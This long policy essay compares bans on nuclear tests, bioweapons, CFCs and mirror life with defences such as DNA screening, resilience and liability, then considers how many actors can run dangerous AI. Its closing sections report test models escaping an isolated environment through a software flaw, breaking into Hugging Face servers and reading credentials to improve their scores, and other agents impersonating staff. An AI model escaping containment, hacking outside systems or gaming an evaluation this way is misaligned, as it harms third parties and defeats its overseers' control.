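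Every country wanted to be rid of smallpox, so eradication involved little conflict of interest. Its success shows that states can all complete a difficult task, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would all give up something they want.

### Mirror life: agreeing before anyone can do it

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) gives an expert estimate that it would take another 10 to 30 years of work.

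In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They argued that immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without provoking an adequate defence. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so mirror versions might survive outdoors. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species.

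Researchers considered a safeguard in which mirror bacteria would be designed to live only on a substance found in laboratories. But once somebody had built such a bacterium, removing the safeguard would be comparatively easy. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. This is therefore a single-use harm, meaning that one release could be enough to cause widespread damage.

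Several of these scientists had wanted to create mirror life. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Katarzyna Adamala had worked towards mirror cells. Members of the group later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research with that goal had stopped. After a meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

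#### From a warning to rules

Official bodies took up the subject of mirror life in 2026. The World Health Organization published guidance in February, and in March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum to set limits. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a moratorium. In July the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, though it notes that stopping everyone in the country from doing such research would require new legislation. Researchers discussed governance again in Singapore in September. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that no binding global ban exists and that many of the new restrictions do not apply to private funding.

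RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as a world in which every actor able to create mirror life chooses not to, now and in the future. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early warnings and think that once an experiment succeeds, it might already be too late to contain the organism. They want the United States to work with China in particular, and to promise never to build mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. Such a promise gives up little if the organism would be useless as a weapon because it would also attack its owner, but they warn that some government might believe it could control the organism.

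Scientists still disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that some short mirror proteins provoke strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. According to a UK government note, reversed molecules might also make the bacteria worse at invading cells, and nobody knows how the two effects would balance. Participants at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) also held widely different views. Researchers can test some of this with isolated mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, but they cannot settle how a whole organism would behave without making one.

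#### Where to draw the line

Mirror molecules are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so a ban on all mirror biology would hold back useful medicines. Adamala and colleagues want to forbid work aimed at mirror organisms and the production of a complete mirror genome or set of proteins. Restricting the mirror ribosome, a machine that would make mirror proteins, is disputed because it could simplify drug production but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

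Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, argues in BBC Science Focus that the line should be drawn well before the final step, so that crossing it slightly does not cause the disaster. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science foundation, prefers narrow, clear limits to sweeping frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). An early line leaves more room for error, but it also forbids more useful work, which gives more people a reason to oppose it.

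Time matters as well. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that falling costs would widen the range of people who might try to make mirror life, and each would add to the risk. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota built an ordinary, non-mirror cell from lifeless parts, and it could grow and divide for a few generations.

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the pause so far to five conditions: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into mirror organisms, the researchers were few, no state was racing to be first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. One case cannot show that all five were necessary, and most of them could change. A promise not to do something is also easy to keep while nobody can do it. The understanding against pregnancies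 from edited embryos lasted three years before somebody with the ability broke it.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Benefit forgone | Type of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Nine nuclear states and some others | High, except for tiny explosions | Small for experienced powers, large for newcomers | Mostly cumulative | Fewer than a dozen tests since 1996 |
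| Spread of nuclear weapons | Perhaps a few dozen states | Moderate | Large for a threatened state | Mostly cumulative, though one war could be catastrophic | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | Many states, some groups | Low | Small for most armies | Single-use for the worst contagious agents, otherwise cumulative | A huge programme stayed hidden for years |
| Chemical weapons | Many states, some groups | High for use, lower for stocks | Usually small | Cumulative | Declared stocks gone, some use continued |
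| CFCs | Many companies | High, after a delay | Small once substitutes existed | Cumulative | Almost eliminated |
| Smallpox eradication | About 31 countries had to succeed | High | None | One failure could undo the rest | Complete |
| Mirror life | None yet | Probably low | Apparently small | Single-use | Untested |

Whether a universal rule is adopted and kept seems to depend more on what people have to give up than on how many are capable of breaking it. Talks on nuclear weapons failed in 1946, when only one state had the bomb, while the Montreal Protocol succeeded despite a great many producers and users of CFCs. Most armies had little use for gas or germs, and most companies could replace CFCs. Those who broke the rules usually had more to gain from doing so than others did, as with North Korea's isolated government and a Syrian government fighting for survival.

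Detecting a violation helps only if somebody is willing and able to respond. North Korea still built nuclear weapons after inspectors exposed its false declaration. Detecting CFC-11 emissions led to a quick remedy because a government could act against its own companies.

Most of these rules worked despite some violations. The bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and CFCs each did much good, but all three would have failed if one violation had been enough for catastrophe. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the foam makers might have behaved differently if a single tonne of CFC-11 could have ended civilization. It is still fair for people who want the catastrophe or would cause it by accident.

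Seven cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since the favourable ones tend to occur together. CFCs were replaceable and their emissions were visible and cumulative, so nobody knows how the protocol would have fared if only one of these had been true. States also tend to sign treaties that require what they were already willing to do, so high compliance may reflect easy demands. The cases are all famous treaties and campaigns, which leaves out bans that diplomats discussed only in private.

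Undetected violations bias the record in the same direction. If the Soviet Union had survived and nobody had defected from its weapons programme, it would appear today to have complied. If five secret weapons programmes each had a 10 per cent chance of exposure, all five would stay hidden 59 per cent of the time.

Even a record with no violations is weaker evidence than it seems that a rule will be kept. If the chance of a violation were 9.5 per cent a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of thirty years without one.

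## Protection that does not need everyone to refrain

The bans on chemical weapons and CFCs survived some violations. Several other kinds of protection are designed on the assumption that some capable actors will perform the dangerous act. These protections are meant to make the act fail, limit the damage or make attempts rarer.

Describing them takes one more term in the earlier formula. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe. If each of *N* actors independently makes an attempt with probability *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

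1 − (1 − *ps*)ᴺ

If an average of ten people will make an attempt and nothing stops them, catastrophe is almost certain. Defences that stop 90 per cent of attempts still leave a 63 per cent risk, and lowering the risk to 1 per cent requires stopping 99.9 per cent. But if there is only a one in ten chance that anybody tries, stopping 90 per cent of attempts lowers the risk to 1 per cent.

### Protective technology first

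Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, concerns the order in which technologies arrive. If amateurs were going to be able to engineer a deadly virus in 2035, and a good general defence were going to be ready in 2045, speeding up the defence by five years would shorten the dangerous period as much as delaying the virus by five years. Speeding up the defence needs no agreement from the people who might make the virus, and one rich country could pay for it.

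The policy costs money, and someone has to judge correctly which technologies are protective. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues suggested in 2022 that some make a risky activity safer, as better-sealed laboratories do, some defend people against harm, as vaccines do, and some replace a dangerous technology, as the substitutes for CFCs did. Substitutes are perhaps the most attractive because they remove the reason to use the dangerous technology. But many technologies, such as software that finds security flaws, help both attackers and defenders.

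Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea in 2023, called "defensive acceleration". He wants faster progress on technologies that favour the defender against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. He argues, partly on political grounds, that where defence is easy, people can protect themselves and nobody needs the power to watch everyone else. In a 2025 follow-up, he also supported making people liable for harm done with AI. If liability proved too weak, he was willing to consider a universal restriction, in the form of a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI.

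### Resilience

A defence tries to defeat an attack, while resilience is the ability to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on a paper of the same name by Bernardi and colleagues, describes how they divide responses into avoidance, defence and remedy. The essay gives the example of a city that knows how to restart its own electricity supply after a cyberattack. In the terms used earlier, resilience raises *T*, the number of acts needed to cause a disaster.

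In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available. If they are right, training models to behave well and keeping them away from dangerous people will both leave gaps. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks. They argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies.

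Resilience has practical advantages over a ban. A country can strengthen its own power grid without asking any other country, and the work helps after a storm as well as after an attack. Resilience requires spare capacity that sits idle in most years, which makes it an easy target for budget cuts.

How well such protection works depends on whether institutions can keep up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while people and institutions speed up very little. Kapoor and colleagues agree that institutions change slowly, but they expect this to slow AI's effects, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse fear it will slow the response to them.

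Slow institutions protect less against misuse than against sudden economic change. A hospital cannot adopt a new drug until regulators approve it, but a lone attacker needs nobody's approval. The attacker does still need equipment and practical skill.

### Software security as a test

Software is a good test of these ideas because attackers and defenders use much the same AI tools. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in important programs. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. Anthropic (2026) published these totals for open-source software up to 2 November.

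| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Of the reported flaws, 3,225 went out without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the figure of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report.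 Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12 per cent of the reported flaws, or 4 per cent on the narrower count. Between early September and early November, Anthropic found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, and the number marked "fixed" rose by 15.

KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws and has some reason to be harsh, but the burden on maintainers is real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. They had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed nine. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too.

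Companies that own their code have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs for one release of its Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. Repairs evidently come much faster when whoever finds a flaw can also fix it.

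#### Does finding more flaws help defenders?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that more searching by both sides may first help attackers and later help defenders. This happens in a simple model where attackers and defenders each independently find a share *x* of a program's flaws, and defenders immediately fix every flaw they find. The share that attackers know about and can still use is *x*(1 − *x*). It rises from 9 per cent when each side finds a tenth of the flaws to 25 per cent when each finds half, then falls back to 9 per cent when each finds nine-tenths.

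If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the usable share becomes *x*(1 − *x*/2), which never falls as *x* rises. It is 38 per cent when each side finds half of the flaws and 50 per cent when each finds nine-tenths. In this model, better tools will keep helping attackers unless defenders promptly fix more than half of the flaws they find. The open-source figures are well below half, although many of the reported flaws are recent and attackers may never find most of them.

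#### How many flaws attackers use

Organizations that assign ID numbers to security flaws recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed stable. VulnCheck confirmed attacks on a similar share of AI-found flaws in the first half of the year, 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

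Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays stable, the number they exploit rises as the total grows. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones during the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google, which counts far fewer, saw the average rise from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. But Google's figures also show exploitation growing more slowly than discovery, and in July Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported no increase in the US government's list. One reason may be that defenders often find flaws before attackers do. Of the 433 flaws that Google fixed in a single Chrome update, Google itself had found 401.

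Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck reported flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigerators, and an attacker tried to exploit them an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in a public database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for that device in March, so its owners can only shield it from the internet or replace it. French investigators found such controllers among the equipment compromised when saboteurs attacked the refrigerators of about 700 supermarkets.

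So far, defenders have coped by choosing what to fix first. In June the US cybersecurity agency dropped its fixed deadlines and told organizations to start with flaws that attackers already use and machines that anyone can reach over the internet. This is sensible because most successful attacks do limited damage and the victims can recover. It would not be safe enough if exploiting a single flaw could end civilization, even though attackers have ignored 98.6 per cent of flaws.

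### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Protection can also begin earlier, at a chokepoint such as enriched uranium or perhaps advanced AI chips. Synthetic DNA is a less certain chokepoint because many companies sell it.

A laboratory orders DNA by sending the sequence to a supplier. Software compares the sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms, and an expert decides whether any close match matters. Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones, so false alarms take up much of the staff's time. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the order fits their work. It can then ship the DNA, ask for an explanation or refuse the order.

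If one supplier does no screening, an attacker who knows this can buy there, however careful the others are. Even universal screening can fail if refusals stay secret. With ten suppliers that each independently catch 95 per cent of dangerous orders, someone who tries them one after another has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the first refusal alerted the other suppliers, the chance would be 5 per cent. Suppliers could therefore reduce the risk more by sharing information than by slightly improving their software, though they would have to tell competitors about their customers.

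Companies that have promised to screen orders also do so imperfectly. In a test that MIT researchers ran with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped parts of a dangerous virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. Suppliers updated their software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. A laboratory with a machine that makes DNA could bypass suppliers.

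Gene synthesis companies began 2026 under mostly voluntary rules. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members claim about 80 per cent of the market, requires its members to screen orders and customers. American rules issued in 2024 required scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of those rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and member states adopt it.

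Screening is still worth having because it can stop an amateur who doesn't know which suppliers are careless, and a refused order may expose a plot. It would do little against a state, which can make its own DNA, or against a trusted scientist with a plausible reason to order. David Evans's horsepox team, for example, was a university laboratory doing approved research.

### Many authorities instead of one

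The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed fisheries, forests and pastures without a central government or private owners. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom called a system "polycentric" if it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. In studies of policing around Indianapolis in the 1970s, Ostrom and colleagues found that small local departments often served residents better than the large city force.

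Ostrom later applied the idea to climate change. Cities, firms and provinces can cut emissions without waiting for a world treaty, and each can copy what works elsewhere. If one of many authorities is captured or mistaken, it also does less damage than a single world regulator would. The drawbacks are duplicated work and disputes over who is responsible.

Whether several authorities are safer than one depends on whether their powers overlap. If five agencies can each stop the same attacker, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing the plot, all five miss it only 0.03 per cent of the time. But if each agency is solely responsible for one country, and there is one plot in each country, the chance that at least one plot succeeds is 67 per cent. International affairs are mostly closer to the second case, since police rarely have powers in other countries.

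Single-use harms also rule out a practice that Ostrom found in lasting local systems, punishing a first offence lightly and repeat offences more severely. A villager who grazes one cow too many can pay a fine and stay in the community, but a first offence with a doomsday pathogen would already be catastrophic. The unilateralist's curse makes it dangerous even to let countries experiment with different rules.

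### Deterrence and liability

Deterrence lowers *p* by threatening consequences for whoever commits the act. It works only if the perpetrator can be identified and has something to lose. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to name the scientist it held responsible. A government is easier to threaten than an anonymous person, but only if its rivals can tell what it is doing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a possible future in which countries slow down their AI projects because rivals threaten to sabotage them. They doubt that this would be stable, since it depends on each country being able to monitor and sabotage the others' projects.

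Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause. It works especially well on companies and laboratories, even when the harm is accidental, because a firm that expects to pay damages has a reason to spend on safety. Under liability, a regulator does not have to know in advance which precautions are best.

The weakness of liability is that nobody can pay more than they own. If a company worth $1 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

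Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap. Operators of American nuclear plants have to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if any plant has a serious accident. Together, these make about $16 billion available. For AI, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that when a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could add punitive damages for the larger risk. Developers would then pay for part of that risk before a catastrophe that might leave no courts able to collect the money. This works only if small accidents come first and resemble the large one.

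Neither remedy affects the apocalyptic residual. Suing a state is usually futile, and victims can't sue someone who gives a tool away anonymously. Strict liability might also drive a useful business to a country with weaker courts.

### Attacks without an affordable defence

People who favour restriction have a good reply to all these proposals, which is that some attacks may take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against. Barnett and Scher reject defensive acceleration as a sufficient answer for this reason and give biological weapons as their example.

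A vaccine may come too late or not at all. Health authorities approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and an international effort now aims for 100 days. But if infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, within 100 days one case would lead to more infections than there are people on Earth. HIV has killed more than 40 million people, and four decades of research have not produced a vaccine against it.

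But a disease, unlike a bomb, can be contained by blocking only part of its spread. If each infected person infects three others on average, an outbreak shrinks once precautions block more than two-thirds of transmission. For an extremely contagious disease with an average of ten, they have to block more than 90 per cent. No individual precaution has to be perfect, and good masks and cleaner indoor air work against many airborne germs, including unidentified ones. Lengthening the doubling time from three days to ten would cut the number of infections arising from one case over 100 days from billions to about 1,000, which would leave time for a vaccine.

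The pessimistic claim is therefore too broad for contagious disease. It is much stronger for mirror bacteria, because masks and indoor air filters would not protect crops and wild animals. It also holds for easily made nuclear weapons, because no shelter programme could protect ordinary city life from bombs that a neighbour might build.

Partial measures can still reduce the risk a great deal together. Sotos's figures gave a risk of 83 per cent over a century. If screening stopped 90 per cent of attempts, and defences independently stopped 90 per cent of the rest, the risk would fall to about 2 per cent. If one attempt in 20 came from a team skilled enough to get past both, the risk would be about 10 per cent.

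## How many actors can build or run dangerous AI

The number of actors who can do something dangerous with AI depends on what the act requires. If it requires building a new model from scratch, only a few companies can do it. If running an existing model is enough, thousands or even millions of people might be able to. Some acts also require more than access to a model. A person who wants to release a virus still needs a laboratory, but a model may be able to do nearly all the work of an attack on computer systems.

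### Builders, holders and customers

A frontier model is one about as capable as the best in the world. Training it means setting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and this takes enormous computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Some of that went to serving customers rather than training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field. Roughly ten companies are either in the lead or less than about a year behind, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

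Many more actors can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and modify. One of the largest is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which takes up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, it needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips. Heavy use requires more. At tens of thousands of dollars per chip, the equipment costs several hundred thousand dollars. Thousands of companies, universities and government agencies could afford that, and others can rent chips by the hour. Smaller open-weight models run on a single graphics card in a home computer. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best of these smaller models a year or less behind the frontier.

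Customers of a hosted service never hold the model's weights. They send requests to the host's computers, and the host can refuse a request, watch for misuse or close an account. OpenAI alone reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the world total is now surely above a billion. The host need not be the developer, and someone whom one host turns away can try another with weaker rules. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

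| Group | Rough size in late 2026 | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Can train a model at or near the frontier | About ten companies | Governments and chip suppliers |
| Can run the largest open-weight models | Thousands of organizations, and more by renting | Whoever rents out the chips |
| Can run a small open-weight model at home | Probably millions of people | Nobody, in practice |
| Can use a hosted model | Over a billion people | The host |

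The sizes of the first three groups are guesses from prices and published models, and could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

### The gap between open and closed models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the earlier scores of proprietary ones. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

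Benchmark scores probably make the gap between open models and the leading ones look smaller than it is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that model to be at least four months behind and more likely six, partly because it seemed to do better on tests than in practical work. All these estimates also compare only released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released. The estimates apply only to actors with enough chips to run the largest open models. On one widely used index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics card scored 23 points below.

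Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That forecast is doubtful because a follower who learns from the leader's published work and outputs can catch up more easily than overtake.

Even so, a dangerous ability in a released frontier model will probably reach downloadable models within about half a year unless somebody prevents it. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

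### What a falling price measures

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $4.60 in three years.

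For a newly reached level of performance, the price falls about 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. At the slower rate throughout, the $10,000 task would still cost about $96 after three years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, which would bring the price to between $10 and $80 over the same period. At any of these rates, many individuals could afford a task that only an organization could pay for three years earlier.

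These are the costs of running a model that already exists. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the cheaper model. Spending at the frontier has meanwhile risen steeply. Anthropic's computing bill went from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in late 2026. Falling prices therefore allow many more people to run or use a model, but very few more to train the best one. Training a model to match an older frontier model also gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, but the 13-fold figure does not measure how quickly.

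In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok draws a different lesson from the same data. He argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than people suppose, because the leaders' models are getting cheaper too. That is a good point about ordinary customers, but it does not apply to people whose requests a hosted service would refuse, who would choose an open model even at a higher price.

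### How followers catch up

Developers behind the leaders learn a good deal from published research. Chinese laboratories describe genuine innovations in research papers and technical reports, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out, and often release the model weights too. Any competent developer can then use the methods.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a leading model and trains its own model on the answers. In July 2026 the White House's science adviser said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform to do this on a large scale, according to a press release from the House Committee on Homeland Security. Companies can block suspicious accounts, but they have to show customers their models' answers, which can then be used for training. Brookings argues that distillation improves a model only up to a limit, and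 Mowshowitz thinks it explains some of Kimi K3's ability but far from all of it. Preventing distillation would probably only slow the developers that are behind.

Stealing a finished model's weights would be quicker than training a model, and would spare the thief the cost of training. Tothemaonline's *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου* mentions a Financial Times report about gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's protection of their advanced models against state espionage. People also steal or smuggle what they need to train models. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, says Chinese developers have used smuggled American-designed chips and rented data centres abroad to get round export controls.

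Two developers may independently make the same kind of discovery, so secrecy by one of them may achieve little. Physicists faced this problem with fission in 1939, and cryptographers have faced it since.

### Weights that nobody can recall

After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and cut off its own researchers' access, according to its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep them, run them offline and pass them on. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after the release, everyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep using it.

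Holders of a model can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Some models refuse few such requests even without retraining. CNAS reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request from US government testers for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

The unilateralist's curse applies here directly, since one developer's decision to release such a model settles the matter for all the others.

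Defenders of open weights point to benefits that hosted services cannot easily match. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users can adapt a model to their own purposes and keep their data on their own machines. In a July letter quoted by the Atlantic Council, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies argued that open models strengthen competition and keep the gains from AI widely shared. An article in Just Security cites decades of research finding that open software encourages innovation and improves security. Open weights also proved useful for security that July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's staff responded with the help of a Chinese open-weight model running on their own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

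These benefits are substantial, and for most models they probably outweigh the risk. The difficult case is the first model that would let an amateur do something catastrophic. Its developer can wait six months and still release the weights, but cannot recall them after release, which favours delay and outside testing when there is serious doubt. This is a weaker argument for keeping the weights closed permanently, since the same ability may eventually be available elsewhere or good defences may exist.

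### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes three cases. Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models for its operations.

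The chairs concluded that Chinese models had become widespread in the American economy because they are capable and cheap, and that no American open-weight model matches them on both capability and price. Their twelve recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The best available figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of OpenRouter's American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The true share for open-weight models may be higher, because OpenRouter's records miss companies that run models on their own machines, or lower, because its customers may be unusually keen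 on low prices.

Uren finds the report vague about the security risks. The report warns of dangers that ordinary tests might miss, but that warning could apply to any AI system. DoorDash also already treats its models' output as untrusted. Uren prefers the recommendation to build competitive American open models.

The recommendations deal mainly with dependence on China, not with the number of capable actors. A ban on government use would not remove the weights from anyone's computer. A successful American alternative would give everybody, including people in China and criminals anywhere, another strong model to download. Governments could reduce the supply of new weights, but existing copies would remain. Uren (2026) reported in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI that would cover new weights.

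### When the software acts by itself

All these groups consist of people and organizations, but an AI agent that needs no human help with the dangerous act is also a capable actor. AI models increasingly work as agents, carrying out many steps towards a goal with little supervision, for example by writing and running programs.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program OpenAI was using there, and got online through it. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would improve their test results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four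 private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to one highly capable research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but had not asked them to attack anyone outside. The attack happened even though every person involved had refrained from attacking Hugging Face. In this respect, the case is more like the Birmingham smallpox laboratory than a crime. Better containment would have helped, but a promise by OpenAI's staff not to attack anyone would not have.

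In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. In October, agents in a safety evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. Because these incidents all happened during testing, and OpenAI's models had weaker safeguards than usual, they are limited evidence of how often agents would do such things in ordinary use.

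Even a very low rate could matter because there may soon be so many agents. Epoch AI argues in an October article that the computing power now under construction could support over 160 million agents, more than the number of workers in the United States.

### Do copies count separately?

A hundred million agents might all be copies of three or four models. Copies of the same model can share a flaw and tend to act on it together. Compared with the same number of independent agents, they are less likely to cause a harm that takes only one act and more likely to cause one that takes many.

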